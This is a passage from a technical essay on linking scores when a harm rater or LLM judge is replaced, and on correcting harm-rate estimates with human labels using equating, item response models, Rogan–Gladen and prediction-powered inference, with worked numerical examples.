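The old rater scored 150 texts at 0.50 or more, and the new rater scored its top 150 texts at 0.36 or more, so an old threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.36. The two links nearly agree for ordinary texts but differ for the most harmful ones. Kolen shows the same pattern with two versions of a 40-question mathematics test, where linear and equipercentile results were similar in the middle of the scale but differed at the extremes.

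The linear link also converts any new score above 0.78 here to an old score above 1, which is impossible. Some methods avoid this by fixing the ends of the scale. In *The biggest equating study in the world… ever*, Benton and Carroll (2025) developed one that matches the lowest possible scores, the highest possible scores and the means.

Benton and Carroll tested 69 methods on 1,000 real exams. They split each exam into two shorter versions with some questions in common, gave each method data from only a sample of the candidates, and compared the resulting conversion with one based on all the candidates. At least one other method consistently beat equipercentile linking without smoothing, and at least one consistently beat leaving scores unconverted. Many of the remaining methods performed similarly to one another. Benton and Carroll consider the problem largely solved when equivalent groups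 take the two versions, as is the case when both raters score the same texts.

A developer with enough shared texts therefore has little reason to worry about which formula to use. But both versions in that study came from the same exam and measured much the same thing, while two harm raters may measure different things.

### Few texts at the harmful end

In the table of 1,000 texts, converting an old score of 0.90 depends on ten texts. Another random sample could contain four such texts or sixteen, and the matching new score would change as a result. For a harm that appears in one of every 10,000 conversation turns, even a sample of 10,000 turns would contain about one example.

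Analysts can smooth the two distributions before matching them, or smooth the conversion curve afterwards. Moses explains that both methods reduce random error but introduce some bias. Smoothing can't add information the sample lacks, so a smooth curve through ten texts may look more trustworthy than it is.

A better solution is to add texts that either rater scored highly, weighted as in rescoring so that the sample keeps its original mix.

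*Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) proposes something similar for testing language models. If a model's ability falls outside the range the existing prompts cover, a search procedure generates new prompts that the model passes about half the time. A panel of reference models then places these prompts on the existing scale. For a harm rater, the equivalent would be to find or write texts close to the threshold, where small differences between raters change the verdict.

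When the new judge can give only a few different scores, an old threshold may also fall between two of them. If the new judge gives whole numbers from 0 to 10, for example, the old threshold might convert to 6.4. No conversion can separate texts with tied scores or restore an order that the new judge has changed.

### Linking through item response models

An item response model uses the separate answers to a rubric's questions instead of the distribution of one overall score. In the two-parameter model, the log-odds of a yes are:

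log-odds of a yes = a × (θ − b)

Here θ is the text's latent harm level. The difficulty b is the harm level at which yes and no are equally likely, and the discrimination a is how sharply the probability of a yes rises near b. The Rasch model is the special case in which every question has the same discrimination.

For judges that give several grades, *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* uses an extended version of the model with a separate level for each grade. An old judge might have an even chance of awarding 3 or more to a text at θ = 1.0, while a new judge has an even chance only at θ = 1.4. The new judge is 0.4 more lenient at that grade and may differ by a different amount at the next grade.

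These values are comparable only if both sets are on the same scale. Models fitted separately for each year usually don't share a scale, because the software commonly sets the average harm level to 0 and its standard deviation to 1 in each. Common items can connect the two scales. But a question is no longer a common item if the judge has changed, because the new judge may answer it differently. To get common items, the developer needs one unchanged rater, such as a pinned open-weight judge, to answer the same questions in both years.

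The table shows the estimated difficulties of three such questions.

| Question | Difficulty in 2025 | Difficulty in 2026 | 2026 value on the 2025 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | −1.0 | −1.5 | −1.0 |
| Contempt | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Threat | 1.4 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

The mean-sigma method finds the straight line that gives the 2026 difficulties the same mean and standard deviation as the 2025 difficulties. The standard deviation in 2025 is 1.2 times that in 2026, so the slope is 1.2. The mean is 0.2 in 2025 and −0.5 in 2026, so the constant is 0.2 − 1.2 × (−0.5), or 0.8. To convert a 2026 harm level to the 2025 scale, the analyst multiplies it by 1.2 and adds 0.8.

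The average 2026 text, which the software had set to 0, is at 0.8 on the 2025 scale, so average harm has risen by 0.8 of a 2025 standard deviation. The texts were more harmful in 2026, so the pinned judge answered yes more often, which made the questions seem easier.

Real estimates never fit a line this exactly. If only extreme texts trigger a question, the estimate of its difficulty may be very uncertain, and one bad estimate can distort the slope. Different combinations of difficulty and discrimination can also give nearly the same probabilities for the texts in the sample. Characteristic-curve methods therefore compare the probabilities themselves. The Haebara method chooses the line that brings each question's two curves as close together as possible, and the Stocking–Lord method does the same for the expected total score. Analysts can also use concurrent calibration, which fits one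 model to both years' data at once.

Fixed-parameter calibration keeps the old items' values fixed and estimates only the new ones. To introduce a new judge, a developer would have both the pinned judge and the new one answer the questions about the same texts. The pinned judge's values from 2025 set the scale, and the developer uses the model to estimate where the new judge's answers fall on it. The old results stay the same, and the developer can then stop using the pinned judge.

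### How Habba and colleagues extended a benchmark

*Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) used fixed-parameter calibration to add new datasets to a collection of language-model tests without retesting older models. It treated each model as a test-taker with several abilities and each question as a test item.

The researchers first fitted an item response model to one dataset, using answers from a group of reference models. They then sorted the questions into clusters with similar statistical properties and kept the most representative question from each cluster as an anchor. When they added another dataset, they held the existing anchors' values fixed, estimated values for the new questions, and chose new anchors from among them. Later models answered only the anchors, and the researchers used those answers to predict each model's accuracy on the full datasets.

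They tested the method on 395 models with six datasets and on 428 models with 57 subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. With 100 anchors per dataset, the predictions were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average. The error did not grow noticeably as they added datasets. Concurrent calibration was no more accurate, though it took more work with each added dataset.

The predicted rankings were also close to the real ones, but so were those from a much simpler method, calculating each model's accuracy on a random sample of questions. The figures below are rank correlations with the full results.

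| Anchors per dataset | Six datasets: random sample | Six datasets: fixed-parameter | MMLU: random sample | MMLU: fixed-parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | – | – | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| 25 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 50 | – | – | 0.91 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | – | – |

The statistical model helped most when there were very few questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* compared 11 prediction methods on 19 benchmarks and found that a random sample combined with regression beat most of them, which is another reason to doubt the value of elaborate selection. If a developer picks anchors deliberately, the anchors should cover the whole range. When Habba and colleagues instead chose the questions that best separated strong models from weak ones, the errors were substantially larger.

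The method is promising for harm benchmarks whose prompts change, but the results don't show that it would work when the rater changes. The researchers tested factual and reasoning questions, which have answer keys, so there was no rater whose scoring could drift. They also simulated the passage of time by adding the datasets in random order, which left out the changes in language and norms that affect real harm scores.

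Two of the method's limits would matter more for harm scores. On the first dataset collection, the method needed about 100 reference models for reliable results, and 25 were too few. A company with six older chatbots could not use the method in the same way, although it could treat thousands of individual texts as the candidates. An average error of 2 to 3 points is small for a model with 70% accuracy but would exceed a harmful-response rate of 1.5%.

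Researchers are already applying item response models to safety tests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) notes that existing safety benchmarks give every AI model the same items and report simple averages of yes-or-no or thresholded verdicts. A developer who may want to link scores later will need to save the individual verdicts, because averages alone are not enough to fit an item response model.

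### What equating requires

Moses lists the conditions a link must meet to count as equating, and five of them are especially relevant to harm raters. The table applies them to a classifier that scores rudeness and a judge that enforces a policy against dangerous content.

| Requirement | Meaning | Do the two raters meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Same construct | Both measure the same property | No. Polite instructions for making a poison aren't rude but break the policy |
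| Equal reliability | Both contain the same, preferably small, amount of random error | Probably not, though the developer can check by repeating or rewording texts |
| Symmetry | Converting a score to the other scale and back gives the original score | Yes with a linear or equipercentile link, but not with regression |
| Equity | At every harm level, it makes no difference which rater scores a text | No. A crude insult gets a low score only from the policy judge |
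| Population invariance | Every group of texts gives the same link | No. The link depends on the mix of insults and dangerous instructions |

*Invariant Thinking vs. Invariant Measurement*, a commentary on an earlier version of this list, calls equal reliability more of a convenience than a requirement. But equal reliability still matters for flag rates, because they depend on the noise in a rater's scores as well as the average.

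Moses describes the requirements as ideals that no real pair of tests meets perfectly. Two versions of one classifier, trained on slightly different samples under the same guidelines, might come close. A toxicity classifier and a policy judge don't come close, and better statistics can't fix that, because their designers chose to measure different things.

The developer can still produce a concordance, a weaker kind of link that aligns the scales of two different tests for a particular group. American universities use one to compare the SAT and ACT admissions tests. Moses reports that one SAT-ACT concordance gave different results for men and women, largely because mathematics made up half of the SAT score and a quarter of the ACT score. A link between harm raters will likewise differ between chatbots if one rater gives more weight to insults than the other and the chatbots differ in how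 often they insult people.

Matching two distributions doesn't require the scores to have anything in common. A developer could link toxicity scores to random numbers and get a perfectly ordinary-looking conversion table. Moses cites a rule that two tests should correlate at 0.866 or more before anyone publishes a concordance, because at that level one score halves the uncertainty in predicting the other:

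reduction in uncertainty = 1 − √(1 − r²)

Perspective's toxicity scores correlated at 0.66 with Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech scale. By this formula, knowing one score would reduce the uncertainty about the other by only 25%.

A high correlation isn't enough either. Moses describes research on linking American states' school tests. School districts' average scores on two tests correlated at 0.98 or higher, but the links between the tests still differed from state to state.

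A link also carries over the old rater's flag rate, including its false alarms. If the old rater wrongly flagged many harmless mentions of gay people and the new one doesn't, the linked threshold has to drop until the new rater flags as many other texts instead. This keeps the series continuous but changes which texts it counts.

### When a forum link meets a chatbot

Forum comments are easy to collect, so a developer may use them to work out how to convert the old rater's scores to the new rater's scale, then apply that conversion to scores for a chatbot's responses. In this invented example, the old rater reacts to offensive words that the chatbot repeats when refusing a request, while the new rater recognises most refusals.

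| | Forum comments | Chatbot outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old rater: mean (standard deviation) | 0.30 (0.20) | 0.20 (0.15) |
| New rater: mean (standard deviation) | 0.22 (0.16) | 0.08 (0.10) |
| New threshold equivalent to 0.50 on the old scale | 0.38 | 0.28 |

If the scores are normally distributed, the old rater flags about 2.3% of the chatbot's outputs, and the new rater flags only 0.13% with the forum threshold of 0.38. The developer would report that harmful outputs had almost disappeared, even though both raters had scored the same outputs. A threshold of 0.28, fitted on the chatbot's own outputs, would have kept the rate at 2.3%.

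Dorans and Holland (2000), in *Population Invariance and the Equatability of Tests*, introduced measures of how much a link varies between groups. One of them, calculated at a given new score x, is:

RMSD(x) = √(Σ w·(e_g − e)²) / σ

Here e_g is the score converted with group g's own link, e is the score converted with a link fitted on all the texts, w is the group's share of the texts, and σ is the standard deviation of the old scores. If forum comments and chatbot outputs each make up half the sample, a new score of 0.38 converts to 0.50 with the forum link, 0.65 with the chatbot link and 0.53 with the combined link. The RMSD is then about 0.47, or almost half a standard deviation of the old scores.

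An average like this can hide the most important gap, so the developer should also compare the groups directly. Here they differ by 0.15. Testing agencies often check whether such a difference would change a reported score after rounding. For a harm rater, it is more useful to count how many verdicts the difference would change.

The developer can test a link before relying on it:

1. Set aside some texts from each source, language, type of harm and chatbot before fitting the link.
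2. Fit the link on the remaining texts and use it to find the new threshold.
3. In each group, compare the new rater's flag rate on the texts set aside with the old rater's rate on the same texts.
4. Repeat the fit with one whole source left out, and check the link on that source.

The last step is the hardest and the most realistic, since next year's chatbot will be a source that wasn't used to fit the link. Even the link in the example above would pass if it were fitted and tested on random splits of the same forum. Hartmann and colleagues' archive of Perspective scores is suitable for testing a link on a new source, because an analyst could fit the link on 76 of its 77 datasets and predict the flag rate on the remaining one. However, few of the archive's texts resemble a modern chatbot's replies.

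If the groups need different links, the developer can use a separate one for each and report them separately.

### Adding the link's error to the trend

A link estimated from a sample has a margin of error, which the trend inherits. When both raters score the same n texts and the scores are normally distributed, the standard error of a linearly converted threshold is approximately:

SE = σ × √((1 − r)(2 + (1 + r)z²) / n)

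Here σ is the standard deviation on the scale the threshold is being converted to, r is the correlation between the raters, and z is the threshold's distance from the mean in standard deviations. The error grows with z, so it is larger for strict thresholds than for ones near the mean.

In the example with thresholds of 0.50 and 0.38, σ is 0.16 and z is 1. With a correlation of 0.9 and 1,000 shared texts, the standard error is about 0.003. Even an error this small moves the flag rate by about 0.48 percentage points if 1.5% of outputs fall within each 0.01 of the scale near the threshold.

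Suppose the old rater flagged 16.0% of 5,000 outputs last year, and the new rater, with its threshold at 0.38, flags 14.5% of 5,000 outputs this year. If the outputs are independent, the standard errors are:

| Source of error | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Last year's sample | 0.52 |
| This year's sample | 0.50 |
| Link | 0.48 |
| All three combined | 0.86 |

The combined error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. If the developer ignores the link's error, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.9 points to a fall of 0.1, which looks like a real improvement. Including the link's error widens the interval, which then runs from a fall of 3.2 points to a rise of 0.2, so the developer can no longer rule out that nothing changed.

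Reducing the error from the link requires more shared texts, and quadrupling them to 4,000 would halve it. Scoring more of this year's outputs would not reduce it. The same link affects every result after the changeover. If it makes this year's flag rate half a point too low, next year's will probably be too low by a similar amount, so comparing those two years is safer than comparing either with earlier years.

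For equipercentile links and scores that aren't normally distributed, the developer can estimate the error by resampling. A computer draws a new sample of the same size from the shared texts, with repeats allowed, then refits the link and recalculates this year's flag rate. The standard deviation of that rate over about a thousand repetitions is the link's standard error. If the shared texts include several answers to each prompt, it should draw prompts with all their answers, because similar answers would otherwise make the link look more precise than it is.

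None of this covers the error from fitting the link on the wrong kind of text. In the forum example, a million comments would give a very precise threshold of 0.38, but it would still be wrong for the chatbot. Kolen makes the same distinction for exams, where random error is fairly easy to calculate but systematic error is much harder to estimate. The developer can at least recalculate the trend using a link fitted on each plausible group of texts and publish the range. If the direction of the trend depends on which link the developer picks, the scores don't support a claim of improvement. Kolen says the error is sometimes so large that it is better not to equate at all.

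## Estimating true harm rates with human labels in each period

Linking continues an old series but also preserves the old rater's mistakes. A developer who mainly wants to know how much harm there was can instead drop the old scale and estimate the true rate separately in each period. People label a random sample of that period's outputs, and the developer uses their labels to correct the results from whichever rater is in use. The rater can change every year because each result estimates the same quantity, the share of outputs that people judge harmful. This method requires human labour, and a lot of it when the harm is rare.

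### Solving the flag-rate identity for the true rate

The identity q = p·s + (1 − p)·f gives the flag rate q for a known true rate p. Rearranging it gives the true rate for a known flag rate:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If no output were harmful, the rater would still flag a share f, so the numerator subtracts f from the observed flag rate. The denominator is how much the flag rate would rise if every output went from harmless to harmful.

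In the opening example, the flag rate fell from 4.54% to 2.38% when the developer changed raters. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the same estimate of the true harm rate for both raters.

| | Old rater | New rater |
|---|---|---|
| q − f | 4.54% − 3% = 1.54% | 2.38% − 1% = 1.38% |
| s − f | 80% − 3% = 77% | 70% − 1% = 69% |
| Estimated true rate | 2.0% | 2.0% |

This works neatly because the example gives the exact values of s and f. A real developer has to estimate them from texts that people have labelled, and small errors can change the result a lot. If the developer estimated the new rater's false-positive rate at 1.5% instead of 1%, the estimated true rate would drop from 2.0% to 1.3%. A false-positive estimate of 2.5% would make the estimated true rate negative. A random sample of 1,000 labelled outputs, about 980 of them harmless, leaves a margin of error of roughly 0.6 percentage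 points on f, so an error of half a point is quite possible.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the estimator to language-model judges and give its approximate variance. In the notation for harm, it is:

Var(p) = [q(1 − q)/N + (1 − p)²·f(1 − f)/m₀ + p²·s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

N is the number of outputs that only the rater has scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful outputs in the labelled sample. The main reason the standard error can be large is the denominator, s − f. When s − f is 0.1, the standard error is ten times what it would be if s − f were 1.

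A second problem with rare harm is that the corrected estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone. With the new rater, 10,000 scored outputs and 1,000 random labels, the corrected estimate has a standard error of 0.58 percentage points. Counting the 20 or so harmful outputs among the 1,000 labels, without using the rater, gives a standard error of 0.44 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected estimate beats plain human labelling. Suppose a judge is equally accurate on harmful and harmless texts and has scored an unlimited number of outputs. If half the outputs are harmful, the judge must be right about 85% of the time. By the same formula, it must be right more than 98% of the time if 2% of the outputs are harmful.

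Their own tests used general quality judgements, not harm. In simulations, the usual confidence interval around a raw judge score almost never contained the true value, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, the correction reduced the bias for all six models tested. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, and none of the seven judges was good enough to beat human labels alone. Intervals that wide can separate a strong chatbot from a weak one, but they are too wide to give a useful estimate of a 2% harm rate.

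### How accurate safety judges are

In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested four safety judges on 596 responses to harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, treating the majority verdict of three human annotators as correct. One judge was a classifier trained for HarmBench, and the others were small open language models given a short rubric. Gao reports recall, or sensitivity, and precision, the share of flagged responses that were really harmful. The last two columns of the table are calculated from those figures.

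| Judge | Recall | Precision | False-positive rate | Flag rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 16% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 13% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 1% | 3% |

The annotators judged about 45% of the responses harmful. If a developer switched from the classifier to the smallest Qwen model, the flag rate would fall from 53% to 3% on the same responses. The Rogan–Gladen formula could not reliably correct the 3% figure, because it divides by s − f, which is only about 0.05 for that model. An error of one percentage point in the flag rate would become an error of 19 points in the estimated harm rate.

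These judges are weak by current standards, and Gao left commercial models for later work. Gao also did not tune the judges' instructions, so the low recall may be partly due to the wording. The classifier had an advantage because HarmBench's developers built this dataset to validate it.

Gao suggests a simpler correction for judges that flag too much: multiply the flag rate by the judge's precision. For the classifier, this gives 44%, close to the true 45%. But the correction would greatly overestimate harm on a safer model, because precision depends on how common harm is. If only 2% of responses were harmful and the classifier kept its error rates, it would flag about 18% of responses, and only 11% of those flags would be correct. Multiplying by the old precision of 83.5% would give a harm rate of 15% instead of 2%.

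Some newer evaluation methods are more accurate. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six methods, including the HarmBench classifier, on two sets of labelled responses. The most accurate was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores the response on each. The harder set left out refusals and had 330 responses, 73 of which people judged harmful. JADES classified 95.2% of the 330 correctly, with a false-positive rate of 3.9%. The judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark classified 85.5% correctly, but only 64.7% of the responses it flagged as harmful had been labelled harmful by people.

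The two judges' flag rates on that set were much closer than their accuracy. Mu's figures imply that JADES flagged about 77 responses and the JailbreakBench judge about 85. The JailbreakBench judge made about 30 false alarms and missed about 18 harmful responses, and these errors partly cancelled out in its flag rate. They would not cancel out on a model that rarely misbehaves, because nearly all the errors would be false alarms. If 2% of a model's responses were harmful, even a false-positive rate of 3.9% would produce nearly twice as many false alarms as there were harmful responses. The false-positive rate may be lower on a safe model, though, because most of its outputs are plain refusals, which are easier to judge than the responses in this set.

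### Correcting the average with prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen estimator needs separate estimates of s and f. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that skips this step and corrects the rater's average error directly. It works for any cheap prediction of an expensive measurement, and survey statisticians have long used a version of it under the name "difference estimator". For harm scores, the steps are:

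1. Run the rater on a large number of outputs and calculate the flag rate.
2. Draw a random sample of outputs from the same source, run the rater on them, and have people label them too.
3. For each labelled output, subtract the rater's verdict from the human one, counting harmful as 1 and harmless as 0. The result is 1 for a missed harm, −1 for a false alarm and 0 when they agree.
4. Average these differences and add the result to the flag rate.

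Suppose the new rater flags 2.38% of 10,000 outputs, and people label another 1,000.

| | Rater flags it | Rater doesn't flag it |
|---|---|---|
| People judge it harmful | 14 | 6 |
| People judge it harmless | 10 | 970 |

There are 6 missed harms and 10 false alarms, so the average difference is (6 − 10)/1,000, or −0.4 percentage points. The estimated true rate is 2.38% − 0.4%, or 1.98%.

The variance has one part for each set of outputs:

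Var(p) = v_r/N + v_d/n

Here v_r is the variance of the rater's verdicts on the N unlabelled outputs, and v_d is the variance of the human-minus-rater differences on the n labelled ones. In the example, v_r is 0.0238 × 0.9762, or about 0.023, and v_d is 0.016 − 0.004², or about 0.016. The standard error is 0.43 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1% to 2.8%. Using only the human labels, which include 20 harmful outputs, gives an interval of 1.1% to 2.9%, so scoring 10,000 extra outputs narrows it very little.

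*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* writes v_d in terms of the rater's error rates, which explains the disappointing result:

v_d = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)f − (p − q)²

The first two terms add up to the share of outputs on which the rater and the people disagree. The corresponding variance for human labels alone is p(1 − p), which is close to p when harm is rare. As a rule of thumb, the rater therefore helps only if it makes fewer mistakes than there are harmful outputs. The new rater is wrong on 1.6% of outputs and the true harm rate is 2%, so it helps slightly. The old rater is wrong on 3.3%, so using it this way would increase the estimate's error.

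*PPI++* (2023) fixes this weakness by deciding how much weight to give the rater:

p = human rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled outputs − flag rate on labelled outputs)

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 uses the human labels alone. The developer chooses the value that minimises the variance of the estimate, which for the new rater is about 0.53. A poor rater gets a weight near zero, so it has little effect on the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the rater is biased.

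*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* also proves that prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan–Gladen estimator in large samples. For yes-or-no verdicts, it finds that the tuned version of prediction-powered inference is as precise as the best estimator its theory allows.

### How many labels a developer needs

To get a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus E, a developer needs about 1.96²·v/E² labels, where v is the variance each label contributes. The table applies this formula to the two raters from the opening example, with a true rate of 2% and a target of plus or minus 0.5 percentage points. It assumes the rater has scored so many outputs that the unlabelled outputs add no error.

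| Method | Labels needed, old rater | Labels needed, new rater |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3,010 | 3,010 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 8,220 | 4,490 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 5,030 | 2,430 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | 2,200 | 1,800 |

Even the best method needs 1,800 labels a year. Measuring a change between two years with the same precision takes more, because the errors in both years' estimates affect the result. With 1,800 labels in each year, the margin of error on the change is about 0.7 percentage points, so a fall from 2% to 1.5% could easily be chance. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many labels.

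The rater is far more useful when harm is common, as it often is on deliberately difficult test sets. If the true harm rate is 30% and the rater has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, achieving a margin of error of 3 percentage points takes about 900 human labels without the rater and about 280 with plain prediction-powered inference.

The small samples in published examples may not be enough in other cases. Lee and colleagues describe a case in which about 200 labels produce an interval less than 10 percentage points wide, but the corrected rate is zero, so one side of the interval is cut off. By their variance formula, the same judge would need about 640 labels if the true rate were 50%.

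Random sampling requires too many human labels to be practical for very rare harms. OpenAI forecast about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 conversation turns. Estimating a true rate of that size to within half its value would take nearly 180,000 human labels.

It helps to label more of the outputs that the rater flagged, and then weight the two groups by their real shares:

p = q × (harmful share of flagged outputs) + (1 − q) × (harmful share of unflagged outputs)

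With the new rater, a developer could label all 238 flagged outputs and 762 of the other 9,762. The standard error would then be about 0.30 percentage points, compared with 0.35 for tuned prediction-powered inference with labels for 1,000 randomly chosen outputs. Most of the remaining error comes from the unflagged group, where labellers would find only about five harmful outputs among the 762 they checked. Labelling only the flagged outputs would measure the rater's precision but not how many harmful outputs it missed.

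### Testing whether harm is below a limit

Sometimes a developer only has to show that the true rate is below some limit. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, designed a test for this and tried it on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot safety data. It converts the limit α into the flag rate that an imperfect rater would produce at that limit:

α′ = f + (s − f)·α

The test then subtracts a safety margin to allow for random variation in the flag rate and errors in the estimates of s and f. The model passes only if its flag rate is below the resulting threshold.

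Suppose the limit on the true harm rate is 3%, and the developer has the new rater's verdicts on 10,000 outputs and human labels on 1,000 random outputs. A true harm rate of 3% corresponds to a flag rate of 1% + 0.69 × 3%, or 3.07%. Keeping the risk of passing an unsafe model to 5% requires a margin of 0.77 percentage points, so the flag rate must be below 2.30%. The model's flag rate is 2.38%, so it fails even though its true harm rate is only 2%.

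If the developer knew s and f exactly, the margin would shrink to 0.28 points and the model would pass comfortably. Feng and colleagues call this difference the "Oracle Gap", and every practical method they tried had it. Prediction-powered methods had more power than the test Feng and colleagues propose. They accept the lower power because their test shows how good the judge is, which helps in choosing a better one. In this example, the 1,000 human labels would be enough on their own, since 20 harmful outputs in 1,000 just passes the ordinary test for a 3% limit.

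### Reusing labels for another model or year

Measuring the rater's errors once and applying the correction to every later model would require fewer expensive human labels. Whether this works depends on the method and on what has changed.

Suppose the true rate rises from 2% to 4%, while the new rater keeps its sensitivity of 70% and false-positive rate of 1%. Its flag rate rises to 3.76%. Prediction-powered inference with last year's labels would subtract the old average error of 0.38 points and give 3.38%, which is too low. The Rogan–Gladen estimator gives (3.76 − 1)/69, the correct 4%. Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason, and it was the only estimator in their simulations that stayed unbiased when the true rate differed between the labelled sample and the test data.

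That advantage disappears if s and f change as well. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each misbehave half the time. A judge that is equally accurate on both scores the first 0.46 and the second 0.60. Correcting each score with the judge's error rates on that system gives 0.50 for both. But correcting the second system's score with the first system's error rates gives (0.60 − 0.16)/0.60, or 0.73, which widens the false gap between the systems from 14 points to 23.

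Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same thing in real data, using exam-style questions with known answers. Two judges graded the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. On biology questions, Gemma was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. These are the results with one of the judges, Mistral Large:

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
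|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The raw scores put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction more than doubled the error. Only prediction-powered inference put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead by 10 points. The judge was very poor at grading Gemma's biology answers, with an s − f of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. On mathematics questions, the judges were better and the models almost tied, but the shared correction still gave Qwen a clear lead.

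Fiedler recommends that evaluators estimate sensitivity minus the false-positive rate (s − f) for each model and treat a large difference between models as a warning. This check can miss differences in the rater's errors when s and f change together. In Chouldechova and colleagues' example, s and f are each 14 points higher for the second system, so s − f is 0.60 for both systems. Evaluators need to compare s and f separately, and Fiedler's reporting checklist asks for both.

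Chouldechova and colleagues want evaluators to report a judge's errors separately for each system and each type of test. They cite a study in which measured attack success fell as the tested models' responses got longer, and suggest that the judge's accuracy may have varied with length. If newer chatbots write longer answers than older ones, that kind of variation in accuracy would alone produce a trend in measured harm.

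Language drift and new styles of refusal can change the rater's sensitivity (s) and false-positive rate (f) from one year to the next, even if the rater doesn't change. A developer who has people label a new random sample for each model in each period doesn't have to assume that s and f stayed the same. If the rater changes within a period, the developer can safely reuse that period's human labels by running the new rater on the same outputs.

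### When the labellers disagree

All these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that labellers agree or settle their differences by a fixed procedure, and leave disagreement to future work. When harms are rare, labellers' errors can matter as much as the automated rater's. If labellers caught every harmful output but also marked 1% of the harmless ones as harmful, a true rate of 2% would be estimated as about 3%, and collecting more labels would reduce the random error but not this bias.

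Labellers also differ in strictness, so a change in who does the labelling can shift the labelled rate by itself. The simplest way to prevent this is to assign outputs to labellers at random and keep each labeller's share of the work the same from year to year.

Using the same labellers in every period isn't always possible, because labelling companies hire people for short projects. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, propose using the many-facet Rasch model to adjust for differences between labellers. Their version estimates how severe each labeller is and how strongly they avoid the ends of the scale, a tendency called centrality. If only the top score on a five-point harm scale counts as a violation, a labeller with strong centrality will report almost no violations.

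The labellers' work has to overlap, as it did in Kennedy and colleagues' project. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest three to five labellers per output, but say this is not enough if separate groups label separate batches.

The method was tested on 6,312 ratings of news summaries, which 15 people had scored from 1 to 7 for qualities such as accuracy and coherence. The summaries came from 19 sources, mostly language models. Some raters were consistently harsher than others, and one was both harsh and unusually likely to choose scores near the middle of the scale. On the raw averages, a model called T5 ranked first among the language models. After the adjustment, two models trained on human feedback moved above both T5 and the summaries written by people.

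Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call this a proof of concept, and there is reason to be cautious about the new ranking. Most raters scored all 19 summaries of each article they were given, which should already have spread harsh and lenient raters fairly evenly over the models. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish also fitted a separate model for each source because they could not estimate a joint one, and separate Rasch models do not automatically share a zero point. The study was about summary quality, so it does not estimate how much labellers' severity distorts harm rates. *Rating the Raters* (2026) applies the same family of models to harm, using the ten questions of Kennedy and colleagues' hate speech scale.

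A severity correction assumes that labellers look for the same thing and differ only in how strictly they judge it. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) describes a case where that assumption is doubtful. Experts rated AI responses to people with mental health problems, and two of them disagreed in a consistent direction. In 163 of the 170 cases where the first expert gave a response 4 for how well it set boundaries, the second gave it 2. The second expert also rated the responses as more harmful. The researchers consider this pattern consistent with the second expert's emphasis on cultural context and therapeutic engagement.

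Averaging these two experts' labels would produce a harm rate that neither expert accepts, and a Rasch model would treat the second expert's clinical views as rater severity. A developer could instead publish a rate for each standard, with enough labels to support both. If harm falls by one expert's standard and rises by the other's, the trend depends on whose definition the reader accepts. Even with separate rates, the developer can tell whether this year's labellers are stricter than last year's only if both groups label some of the same texts. Overlap among this year's labellers isn't enough.

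## Keeping a fixed reference set useful for years

An anchor set provides overlap between years, which different groups of labellers lack. Its texts and human labels stay the same, so a lasting change in the current judge's scores for those texts means the judge has changed. But the set becomes less useful over time, because its texts can leak into training data, its slang can go out of use, and readers can come to disagree with its labels.

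### Did the judge change, or the product?

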